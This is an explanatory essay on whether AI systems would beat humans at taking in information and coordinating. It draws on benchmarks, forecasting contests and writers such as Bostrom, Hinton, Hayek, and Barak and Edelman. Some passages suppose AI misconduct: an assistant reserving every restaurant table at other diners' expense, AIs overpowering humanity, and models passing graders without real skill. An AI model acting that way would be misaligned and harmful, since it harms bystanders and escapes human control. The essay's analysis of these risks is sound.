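# Would superhuman AI be much better than humans at taking in information and coordinating, and what advantages would follow?

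## What exactly is being claimed?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that does better than the best humans at a given task. Most discussion of it concerns how intelligent a single system might become. Some writers argue instead that AI systems could read far more than people can, keep all of it available and work together far more easily than the staff of a company or a ministry, and that this would make them powerful even if no single system reasoned much better than a talented person. Some of these writers compare an AI with one human being, some with a large firm and some with the whole of humanity, and evidence that settles one comparison can leave the others unresolved.

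### The systems

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A model handles text in *tokens*, pieces that average roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel comes to about 120,000 tokens. The *context window* is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. A model can't use text outside the window unless it learned something from that text in training or a search tool brings the text into the window.

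Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called *weights*, that define the model. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. Each running copy is an *instance* with its own context. Two instances of one model start with identical skills and general knowledge, but if one has spent the morning on a company's accounts, the other has no access to what is in them until a person or program passes the information on. An *agent* is an instance that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, such as looking up train times, comparing fares and buying the ticket. Several agents working in a shared setting form an *AI team*, whether or not they all run on the same weights.

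### Taking in information and working together

Information intake here means receiving information, retaining it and using it in a judgement. For example, a juror receives evidence by hearing testimony. She retains it if she remembers in the third week what a witness said in the first. She uses it when she notices that the witness's account does not fit the phone records and changes her mind about the verdict.

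Current AI systems can clearly take in information faster than people. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that today's language models can ingest several books in seconds. They also expect AI working memory to grow far beyond that of humans. It is less clear that AI systems will use all this information well, and the report cites an argument by N. Lawrence that they might not. Lawrence argues that because people can take in and give out information only slowly, they have to build compact, deep models of the world and of each other, whereas a machine that exchanges information quickly has less need of such models and may never form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI systems seem to acquire human abstractions to some degree by training on human writing, but they leave open whether that is enough.

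Coordination means fitting the actions of several agents together, and it too has separable parts. When a family moves house, they divide the work by having one person pack the kitchen while another takes the beds apart. They pool knowledge when the daughter, the only one who knows the lift is broken, tells the others before anyone picks up the sofa. Their plan also depends on a friend keeping an agreement to bring a van on Saturday.

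Some evidence suggests that coordination is a separate ability rather than a by-product of having clever members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 experiment in which groups solved visual puzzles, negotiated over limited resources and played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and their success had more to do with the members' ability to coordinate than with their average intelligence or the intelligence of the cleverest member.

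### Shared goals and conflicting goals

"AIs will coordinate better" combines two claims that rest on different arguments. One is about agents that want the same outcome and only need to fit their actions together, and the other is about agents that want different outcomes but might still both gain from a deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, calls failure in the first case "miscoordination" and failure in the second "conflict".

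Having the same goal is a strict condition. Two sprinters who both want the gold medal don't meet it, because each wants to be the one who wins. Members of a relay team meet it only if each cares about the team's result and not about anything else, such as who runs the final leg. Few groups of people meet this condition, but a developer can give a thousand agents one identical objective.

When agents have identical goals, they can solve most coordination problems by communicating. One agent announces what it will do and the rest adapt; the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to defect. Problems remain when there is no time or no channel to talk. The survey includes a small experiment on this. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another copy on Indian rules,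 under which they pull to the left. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. Afterwards they failed in 31 of 40, even though both had the goal of letting the ambulance through. These failure rates are little guide to how current models would perform, but the problem is general, because a rule that works when everyone follows it can fail when some agents follow a different one.

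When agents have different goals, an announcement is not enough to coordinate them, because the speaker may gain by misleading the others. They need a way to make binding promises, and sharing the same weights does not give them one. For example, one instance of a model may bargain for a buyer while another instance bargains for the seller. Proposed solutions, such as Wei Dai's idea that AIs with different goals might merge into one agent, rely on mechanisms other than copying.

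Greater ability would also affect miscoordination and conflict differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side's interests to everyone else's detriment. The survey gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which serves the user well but keeps other diners from booking those tables.

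### From Bostrom to the hive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the discussion much of its vocabulary, defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He allowed that it might be a network of computers, but he ruled out companies and the scientific community. He wrote that these groups can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one brain. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

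His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave more attention to groups. It distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice could not do at any speed. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, according to the definition that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book. Companies and universities do not qualify, because they are among the current systems that it must outstrip. Adding members or organising them better can improve a collective.

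The claim about coordination concerns collective superintelligence. The claim about taking in information is harder to classify. Reading quickly is a matter of speed, but a judgement that draws on a million pages at once might be beyond any person, however much time they had.

Collective superintelligence may not matter much once fast minds exist. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence can do anything a collective can at least as well, because it avoids communication overhead and doesn't need tasks that can be divided. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but the guide suggests that a fast mind could try varied approaches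 in turn. If that is right, AI teams matter mainly where engineers cannot make one mind fast enough, or where the work has to happen in many places at once.

Popular descriptions are more vivid than this scheme. AISafety.info, a site that introduces the public to AI risk, describes an advanced AI as a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses, "moving with perfect coordination and sharing information instantly". The site's reasons are that the computing power used to train one model can later run huge numbers of copies, and that these copies should find it easier to coordinate and pass on skills because they share a common structure and know it. LessWrong's list of AI advantages also includes "perfect co-operation", for minds built without self-interest.

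The best-known mechanism comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he says that thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. MIT Sloan quotes him more briefly: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". This applies to copies in training, whose operators keep their weights synchronized, but when instances work on separate jobs, what each has read stays in its own context, and the others get it only if it is sent to them in a message. The hive picture conflates these two situations. AISafety.info's reasons support *easier* coordination, but it gives no argument that coordination would be "perfect" or happen "instantly". Genewein and colleagues more cautiously describe a collective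 of near-identical members in constant contact, like *Star Trek*'s Borg, as one possible form of AI society, alongside a market of very diverse specialists.

### Better than whom?

A team of AIs that outperforms one person is not necessarily remarkable, because ordinary companies do that every day. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes the tasks where companies have this advantage from those where they don't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work divides among thousands of people. A company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 could have chosen its strongest player, but would probably have played little better than that player. Hiring more people doesn't make a company faster, either. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* adds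 that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. So when an AI team does well, it matters whether the task was more like designing an airliner or more like playing Go.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence. It must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010, so that the experts cannot win by building a superintelligence first.

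If the supposed advantage of AI is that it coordinates better, comparing it with "well-coordinated" humans removes most of that advantage from the comparison. Misunderstanding and rivalry make real ministries and research fields a good deal less effective, so an AI team might outperform them through better organisation alone, even if its members were no cleverer than the humans. The best real institutions are therefore a more informative comparison for testing the claim about coordination.

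Real institutions can also use AI. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum essay, proposes watching for the point when AI agents outdo even the most capable human groups at "real-world strategic action". A commenter objected that people with AI tools would keep raising that standard, so AI might become very powerful without ever meeting it. The author agreed that the standard moves but doubted that this would keep humans ahead, since AI agents could adopt most of the same improvements.

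### Three forms of the claim

The **weak form** of the claim is that AI will beat individual people at taking in information and at coordinating. Researchers can test intake directly by giving a person and a model the same documents and scoring their judgements, and can test coordination by putting each in the same role on the same team. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* reports a test of the first kind, in which leading models did significantly better than experienced humans at forecasting which new ventures would succeed. The models could not have relied on memorised answers, because the events had not yet happened. But they may have done better either by taking in more or by reasoning better from the same facts, and a test of intake has to vary the amount of material to tell these apart.

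The **middle form** of the claim is that AI teams will beat the best human organisations. Dwarkesh Patel's picture of fully automated firms is one version. Testing the claim would mean comparing an AI team with a real organisation on the same task, with the same budget and deadline. A single agent with as much computing power as the whole team would be a useful control, because the team's advantage might come from extra computation rather than from working as a team.

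*Superminds Test* (2026) examined MoltBook, a large online society of autonomous AI agents, and found that it did not outperform individual leading models on complex reasoning and often failed even trivial coordination tasks. Most posts got no reply. This is strong evidence against the idea that collective intelligence appears by itself once there are enough agents. It is weaker evidence against the middle form, because nobody had organised MoltBook to get anything done, and an unorganised crowd of humans would also do badly compared with a company like Boeing. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) starts from the similar point that more capable agents do not necessarily form a more capable collective, and examines which failures a given change in a group's rules can fix.

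People disagree about how valuable better coordination would be. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that the number of scientists had grown perhaps a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000 while the total of significant advances stayed about level. The figures are weak evidence, because he had made the measurement himself, using four lists of significant advances, and had not put the research online. He blamed poor organisation, saying that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had picked the easy problems, and a physicist described how experiments on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, had gone from simple to "insanely hard" within a few years. The disagreement matters because if organisation is what holds science back, a well-coordinated AI team could pull far ahead of any human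 institution, but if the problems themselves have become harder, the team would soon run into the same difficulty.

The **strong form** says that AIs' advantage in taking in information and coordinating would be enough by itself to let them overpower humanity. This differs from the middle form in more than scale. Humanity is much worse organised than a good company, which makes it easier to overpower, but it also holds nearly all the land, factories and weapons.

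Few writers defend the strong form in exactly these terms. Hinton does say that a digital superintelligence that wanted control could probably not be stopped, but he bases this on his prediction that such systems will be much more intelligent than people. Arbital lists perfectly coordinated copies alongside much faster thinking, an AI's ability to improve its own algorithms, and the invention of new technologies. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* warns about strategic skills that include persuasion and coalition building, and an agent could read everything ever written and still be bad at both.

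Nobody can test the strong form directly. The nearest substitute would be a contest, in a simulated market or war game, between sides with equal resources and reasoning ability, where one side reads more and coordinates better. Historical cases where a small, well-informed and disciplined group defeated a larger, divided one are looser evidence. Evidence against the claim would come from tasks limited by the physical world. Genewein and colleagues point out that many experiments run in real time and that building things takes time and energy, however well the builders share what they know.

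## How much can an AI system take in, and how much of it can it use?

Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute on average, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Fiction goes slightly faster, at 260 words a minute, because its words are shorter. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, and even under ideal laboratory conditions people reach at most about 800. *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people's reading rate is very close to the rate at which they listen most efficiently, which suggests that the limit lies in understanding language and probably not in the eyes.

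Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is smaller still. Psychologists commonly put its capacity at about four items, though an item can be large. Few people can repeat the digits 106619141945 after one hearing, but anyone who recognises the dates 1066, 1914 and 1945 has only three items to remember.

A third figure often used to compare humans with machines is the estimate by neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whether the task is typing, moving or memorising. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. For typing, this includes which key someone hits but not how hard they hit it. A fast typist types about ten characters a second, and English carries roughly one bit per character because most letters are easy to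 guess from the ones before, which gives 10 bits a second.

The figure measures what people do with information, so comparing it with the number of words a model can read would be a mistake. A fairer comparison is with what a model writes. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, produces 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is several hundred bits a second, using the same arithmetic as for the typist. But much of this output is intermediate reasoning, and reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged would add no bits on Zheng and Meister's measure.

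### A million tokens in hours and dollars

Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A person reading 238 words a minute would need about 52 hours to read that much. Someone who could sustain the laboratory maximum of 800 words a minute would still need almost 16 hours.

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of input as $8 per million tokens. Paying a human $30 an hour to read the same text would cost almost $1,600. OpenAI's closest competing model has similar limits. Its developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, at $10 per million input tokens.

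Reading speed is harder to measure than price. Genewein and colleagues' phrase "several books in seconds" fairly describes the input stage, but users usually wait longer for an answer to begin. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes almost four minutes to start answering, which includes time spent reasoning as well as reading.

AI models are trained on far more text than fits in any context window. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 90,000 years to read day and night. Someone who reads for two hours a day over sixty years would read about 1/18,000 of that text.

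After training, a model's weights retain general knowledge and many specific facts, but not a complete copy of the training text. The model can access the exact text in its context window, but only until the session ends or the window fills up.

### What happens inside the window

Language models draw on a long text through a mechanism called *attention*. For each token, the model computes a score that estimates how relevant each earlier token is to it. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. It carries forward a mixture of information from the earlier tokens, in proportion to their weights. Models do this many times, across dozens of layers.

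Because the weights add up to 1, giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose one token matters and has a score of 10, while the rest score 0. In a text of 8,000 tokens, that token gets 73% of the weight. In a text of a million tokens, it gets about 2%. Real models are more complicated, and training on long texts can teach them to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply, so this dilution is not inevitable. But the example shows why a model may not use a text even when it is in the window.

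In standard attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of a million tokens is 125 times as long as one of 8,000 but needs more than 15,000 times as many comparisons. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, so total computation rises less steeply. Prices reflect some of this increase. AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI charges higher rates for requests above roughly 272,000 tokens.

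A developer can avoid repeating most of this work by storing the intermediate results for a text that will be used again. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for stored text. Anthropic cut its charge for reusing text by 75% in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and the discount on Fable 5.2 is now 98%. Asking a hundred questions about one stored archive therefore costs much less than reading the archive a hundred times.

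### Finding a fact

The easiest test of a long context is to hide a fact in it and ask for that fact. Leading models now do this almost perfectly. A harder version, which OpenAI calls MRCR, places eight very similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one, such as the fifth.

This still caused serious trouble in early 2026. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. On the eight-item test, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85 out of 100 across lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but only 50 across all lengths up to a million. GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47. Newer models have closed most of this gap. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scores 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

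Where a fact sits in the text can also affect how well a model uses it. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing free text. All three made least use of evidence near the middle of the text, even though the texts were only 16,000 tokens long. In another test, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% with texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% with texts of around 20,000, but the longer texts came with different questions, which may have been harder. *UNREAL* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping each question and the relative position of its evidence fixed while adding irrelevant text, up to 100 million tokens.

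### Combining many facts

Good readers do much more than find facts. An auditor may have to count how many of a thousand invoices look suspicious, and no single page contains the answer. OOLONG tests this ability by giving a model many short items and questions about the whole collection. The model can answer them only by classifying the items and adding up the results.

Small errors accumulate quickly in such tasks. If a model classifies each of a thousand invoices with 99% accuracy, it will get about ten wrong, and its chance of making no mistakes is about one in 23,000. That is good enough for a rough count but not for an exact one. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes that leading models have largely mastered an older test, RULER, but not OOLONG. Its own method split long documents into pieces and merged the partial answers. This kept each piece short, but errors in classifying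 and merging compounded as the documents grew.

Other tasks require following a chain, where each step depends on the one before. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between points, like a list of direct flights between cities. One type of question is like asking which cities have a direct flight to Oslo. The other is like asking which cities a traveller can reach from Oslo in a given number of flights. Agentpedia takes scores for both from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the first type, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens. On the second, it fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Mythos 5 did better at both lengths, but it still loses accuracy as the text grows, and it loses much more when it has to follow a chain than when it has to search.

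How hard a long text is for a model depends on the questions asked about it as well as its length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well on the basic versions, but all did far worse as the difficulty rose.

### Keeping track of changes

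*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding of the recent evaluations, tested 30 models on texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Half of its tasks require tracking something that changes. In one, the text describes a hundred tables, each with five cups and three balls, and then gives a very long list of swaps. The model has to state where the balls at one table ended up. Others involve piles of coins, orders on a stock exchange and edits to real software.

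At 512,000 tokens, leading models that found hidden facts almost perfectly often did no better than a naive guess on the cups, coins and stock exchange tasks. The naive guess was a random position for the cups and the starting number in each pile for the coins.

These are the worst cases. Across all six tasks of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better than the naive guess at 128,000 tokens. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, its average result fell from 2.1 to 1.3 standard deviations above the mean of all the models' results. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell further, from 2.0 to 0.5. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, and they used only 50 examples per task for the leading models, so small differences between those models mean little.

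These results are some evidence against the claim that AI takes in information better than people, since a patient person with pencil and paper could get every one of the tracking tasks right, as Yen and colleagues point out. But the longest task would take that person about 27 hours at average reading speed. The researchers also told the models not to write code for these tasks, whereas an agent with ordinary tools could write a short program to follow the swaps. That restriction matters less for material that no simple program can handle, such as a contract that the parties have amended forty times in loosely worded letters. The model would have to keep track of those changes by reading, and the results suggest that it may well fail.

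Giving models more room to reason doesn't reliably help. Huang and colleagues found that models with a reasoning mode tended to lose less accuracy as texts got longer, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. Yen and colleagues ran a better test by comparing reasoning models with the base models they were built from, and the reasoning versions often did worse. Some worked through the list of swaps one at a time until they ran out of room for an answer. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens helped little. However, these were smaller, openly available models, and the leading ones may behave differently.

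### Remembering from one task to the next

A project that lasts for weeks will produce more text than any context window can hold. The usual remedy was *compaction*, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Each summary leaves something out, and after several rounds a coding agent's summary may record that a fix failed but not why. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and did not give a score for how much it helps.

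A test by Anthropic provides a little more evidence for notes in general. It let its models keep files while they played *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which players learn over many attempts which combinations work. According to Samaa TV, the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved an earlier Claude model's. This suggests that newer models are better at deciding what to write down or at using it later, though Anthropic ran the test itself and used only one game.

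Search tools let a model work with document collections much bigger than its context window. Typically, a program cuts the documents into short passages and ranks them by how well they match a query, and the model reads only the best matches. This works well when it is clear what to search for, but badly when the question is about the whole collection or when the crucial passage uses words that nobody thought to search for.

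Models can still get a lot done this way. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. At a rough guess of ten tokens a line, that code would fill the context window 500 times over. The model didn't need to see all the code at once, because this kind of change consists largely of many similar local edits. Redesigning the same system from scratch would be a harder test of how much the model can consider at once.

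None of these methods changes the weights. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026, so it can use later information only if that information is in its context. Developers can train a finished model on new material, but this may damage what it learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Training the model on each conversation would also be risky, since one client's secrets could turn up in another client's answers.

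Models can instead learn from examples in the context window, and this works very well for simple categories. When Huang and colleagues gave models a large set of labelled examples and asked them to label a new one, GPT-5.2 averaged 98 out of 100 across lengths up to a million tokens. Subtler patterns are harder to learn. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, the model reads a top chess player's recent games and predicts the player's next move in a position new to that player. More games should help, or at worst make no difference. But on tasks of this kind, strong models sometimes improved as the text grew to a moderate length, and then most got worse.

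### How an expert remembers

A human expert, by contrast, learns continually just by reading, though she forgets most of the text. A cardiologist who has read thousands of papers can quote hardly any of them, but each one may have slightly changed what she expects to see in a patient, and she can use those expectations the next day without looking anything up.

Experts also learn what to ignore. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for five seconds. A master could rebuild most of a position from a real game, but did little better than a beginner when the pieces were placed at random. Years of play had taught the master to recognize familiar groups of pieces, which didn't help when there were none.

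Lawrence argues that people build compact models of the world because they take in so little information. If so, machines with huge context windows should be worse at building such models. There is some evidence of this. When Yen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B a long history of market data, it found that the answer in two examples was the last number in a list, adopted that as a rule and ignored the rest of the history. But people also jump to conclusions from two examples, and GPT-OSS-120B was a fairly small model from 2025.

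The expert's way of remembering also has drawbacks. If the cardiologist decided ten years ago that a rare side effect was unimportant, she can't reread the page from memory, and she may not even remember deciding that. An AI system that has kept the original text can search it again when a new patient makes the side effect relevant, provided something prompts it to look.

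## Where does more information stop helping?

Even an AI system that had read every document in the world and used them all well would lack some knowledge. People know things they have never written down. They also keep secrets and tell lies. Some facts don't exist until somebody runs an experiment or puts a product on sale, and some events may be unpredictable however much anyone knows.

### Knowledge nobody wrote down

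In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because they lacked "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper knows which ship has room this week, but the ship would be at sea by the time a report reached the planners.

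Such knowledge is easy to put into words, but planners lack it because it is scattered and soon out of date. AI could change that. If shippers used AI agents to book cargo, the agents would leave a record of every empty hold, which another system could read within seconds. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig expect something like this to happen inside firms. It is less likely between firms, because the shipper makes his living from knowing what his rivals don't and has little reason to share his records.

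The philosopher Michael Polanyi called a harder-to-collect kind of knowledge tacit, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

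Some management scholars think that business judgement is also tacit and comes only from practice. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) sets out this objection before describing the test of venture forecasting that NYU Stern reported. The researchers prepared anonymous summaries, each about 500 words long, of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training predicted which projects would raise the most. A score of 0 meant a ranking no better than chance, and 1 meant a perfect ranking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19.

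Everyone had the same 500 words, so the models did not win by reading more about the projects. They probably won because of their training or because they judged more consistently. But the test was small, and Gemini's lead over the best investor falls just short of statistical significance, even before correcting for Gemini being the best of about twenty models. The test also gave investors little chance to use tacit knowledge. An investor who had met the founders might have noticed something that no summary contained.

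Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, used to think that models would struggle because they lack the sense people get from experience of how things tend to go. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that this matters less than he thought. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, but an AI can do one. For one question, the company's agent read Amharic PDFs of election results on the Ethiopian election board's website. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. If he is right, wide reading can replace some tacit knowledge, at least where somebody has kept records of similar cases.

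### Secrets and falsehoods

A company about to make a sealed bid for a contract will not publish the amount, so nobody can find it by reading faster. Wide reading helps more with secrets that leave traces. For example, a company that has not announced its new factory may already have applied for planning permission and advertised for welders.

Reading more can make a reader's judgment worse when the information is false. If forty websites repeat one rumour, a reader who treats them as forty independent reports will be far too confident. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report related mistakes by AI agents in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They gave the agents 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only text from before that date. Several models relied on a launch date circulating on social media instead of a newer official statement.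 In another case, the models relied on published forecasts that overestimated a film's box-office takings.

Human readers make such mistakes too, and the study did not measure whether they make fewer. No one in these examples was trying to fool the models. Someone who wanted to could use another model to write thousands of consistent false articles at little cost.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

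Nobody can read the results of a drug trial that hasn't taken place. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) extends this point to competence in general, arguing that it is impossible to get good at most things without practice on real problems, which is slow. He thinks models are good at programming because the internet is full of actual code, while for most other work they have only descriptions and advice. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

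Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap. He borrows Hayek's idea that whether customers want a product becomes clear only when they choose whether to buy it, so before then there is no hidden fact for a simulator to discover. Automatic tests can also mislead. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. An AI that practised only against those graders would get better at passing the test, but perhaps not much better at programming.

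The Kickstarter result counts somewhat against the Hayekian part of this argument. The best models predicted fairly well which projects would attract more money, even though many backers had not yet made up their minds, presumably because new products resemble old ones. A new kind of product would have fewer precedents. Predicting demand is also easier than building something people want.

Another reply is that AI systems can practise in parallel. Reed himself mentions Dwarkesh Patel's idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which models improve through use across the economy. Ten thousand instances, each working for one day, together collect 27 years of experience. Their developer would still have to combine the lessons in one model without leaking clients' secrets or damaging the model's existing knowledge.

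Parallel practice helps most when the trials are short and don't depend on each other. If a battery trial takes six months and each design depends on the result of the last one, ten rounds take five years, whether one instance works on them or a million. More instances could test more designs in each round and so perhaps need fewer rounds. But they can't find out this year whether a new medicine causes harm after ten years of use. Reed's argument is therefore stronger evidence that AI would gain some abilities slowly, and in public view, than that it would never gain them. He says he does not think superintelligence is impossible.

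### Events too unstable to predict

Small errors in a weather forecast grow over time. If they double every two days, halving the error in today's measurements extends the useful forecast by two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends it by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that companies and countries are unpredictable in a similar way. Errors grow the further ahead anyone looks, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Skill at processing information is therefore most useful over medium timescales, where a problem is hard enough to benefit from analysis but not so far ahead that analysis is useless. Engineers work on that timescale, while CEOs and politicians often have to look further ahead, so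 Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a much bigger advantage as an engineer than as a CEO.

Their evidence comes from human leaders' cognitive scores on Swedish army entrance tests. CEOs of companies with at least 250 employees average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6, compared with 1.2 for doctors. On this argument, if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. The CEOs earned three times as much as the doctors, so their companies could presumably have hired cleverer people if that had seemed worthwhile.

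Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but they argue that people will be able to use those AIs as engineers and advisers. An AI trying to take over would have to beat humans equipped with such tools, and Barak and Edelman doubt that skill at long-range strategy would give it a decisive advantage.

The Swedish scores could also arise if extra intelligence always helped. Suppose that success as a CEO depends equally on ten independent traits, such as intelligence and stamina, and that more of each is always better. Someone three standard deviations above average overall would then typically be only about 0.95 above average on each trait (3 divided by the square root of 10), which is close to the real CEOs' score. The Swedish data also show CEOs' scores rising with company size, from 0.4 for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for the largest, which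 would be surprising if intelligence had stopped mattering.

Critics also object that the human range is narrow. If a study found that postal workers who walk faster deliver hardly any more letters, we couldn't conclude that vans wouldn't help. Barak and Edelman reply with an idea from the theory of computation. Once a computer is general enough to run any program, it can solve any problem that a more complicated computer can, given enough time and memory. They think humanity passed this threshold long ago and is now limited more by its total resources than by the ability of any one mind. But this argument only covers what a system can work out eventually, so it doesn't show how much a company would gain from a chief executive who had read every contract and customer complaint by this evening.

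Leaders may not need to see far ahead. A sailor who can't predict next week's wind can still win a race by being the first to notice each change. An AI that took in news faster than its rivals could revise its plans more often, so each plan would need to hold for only a short time. This is a serious problem for Barak and Edelman, because the AI would have an advantage even if the distant future is unpredictable. The objection applies less to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building a nuclear power station.

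### AI forecasters against human experts

Forecasting contests reward wide reading and good judgement, and people and AI systems can enter the same ones. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts.

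| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The latest scores, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), are too close to show which team is better. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

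ForecastBench, a separate and continuous comparison, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute had earlier projected, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that parity would come in November.

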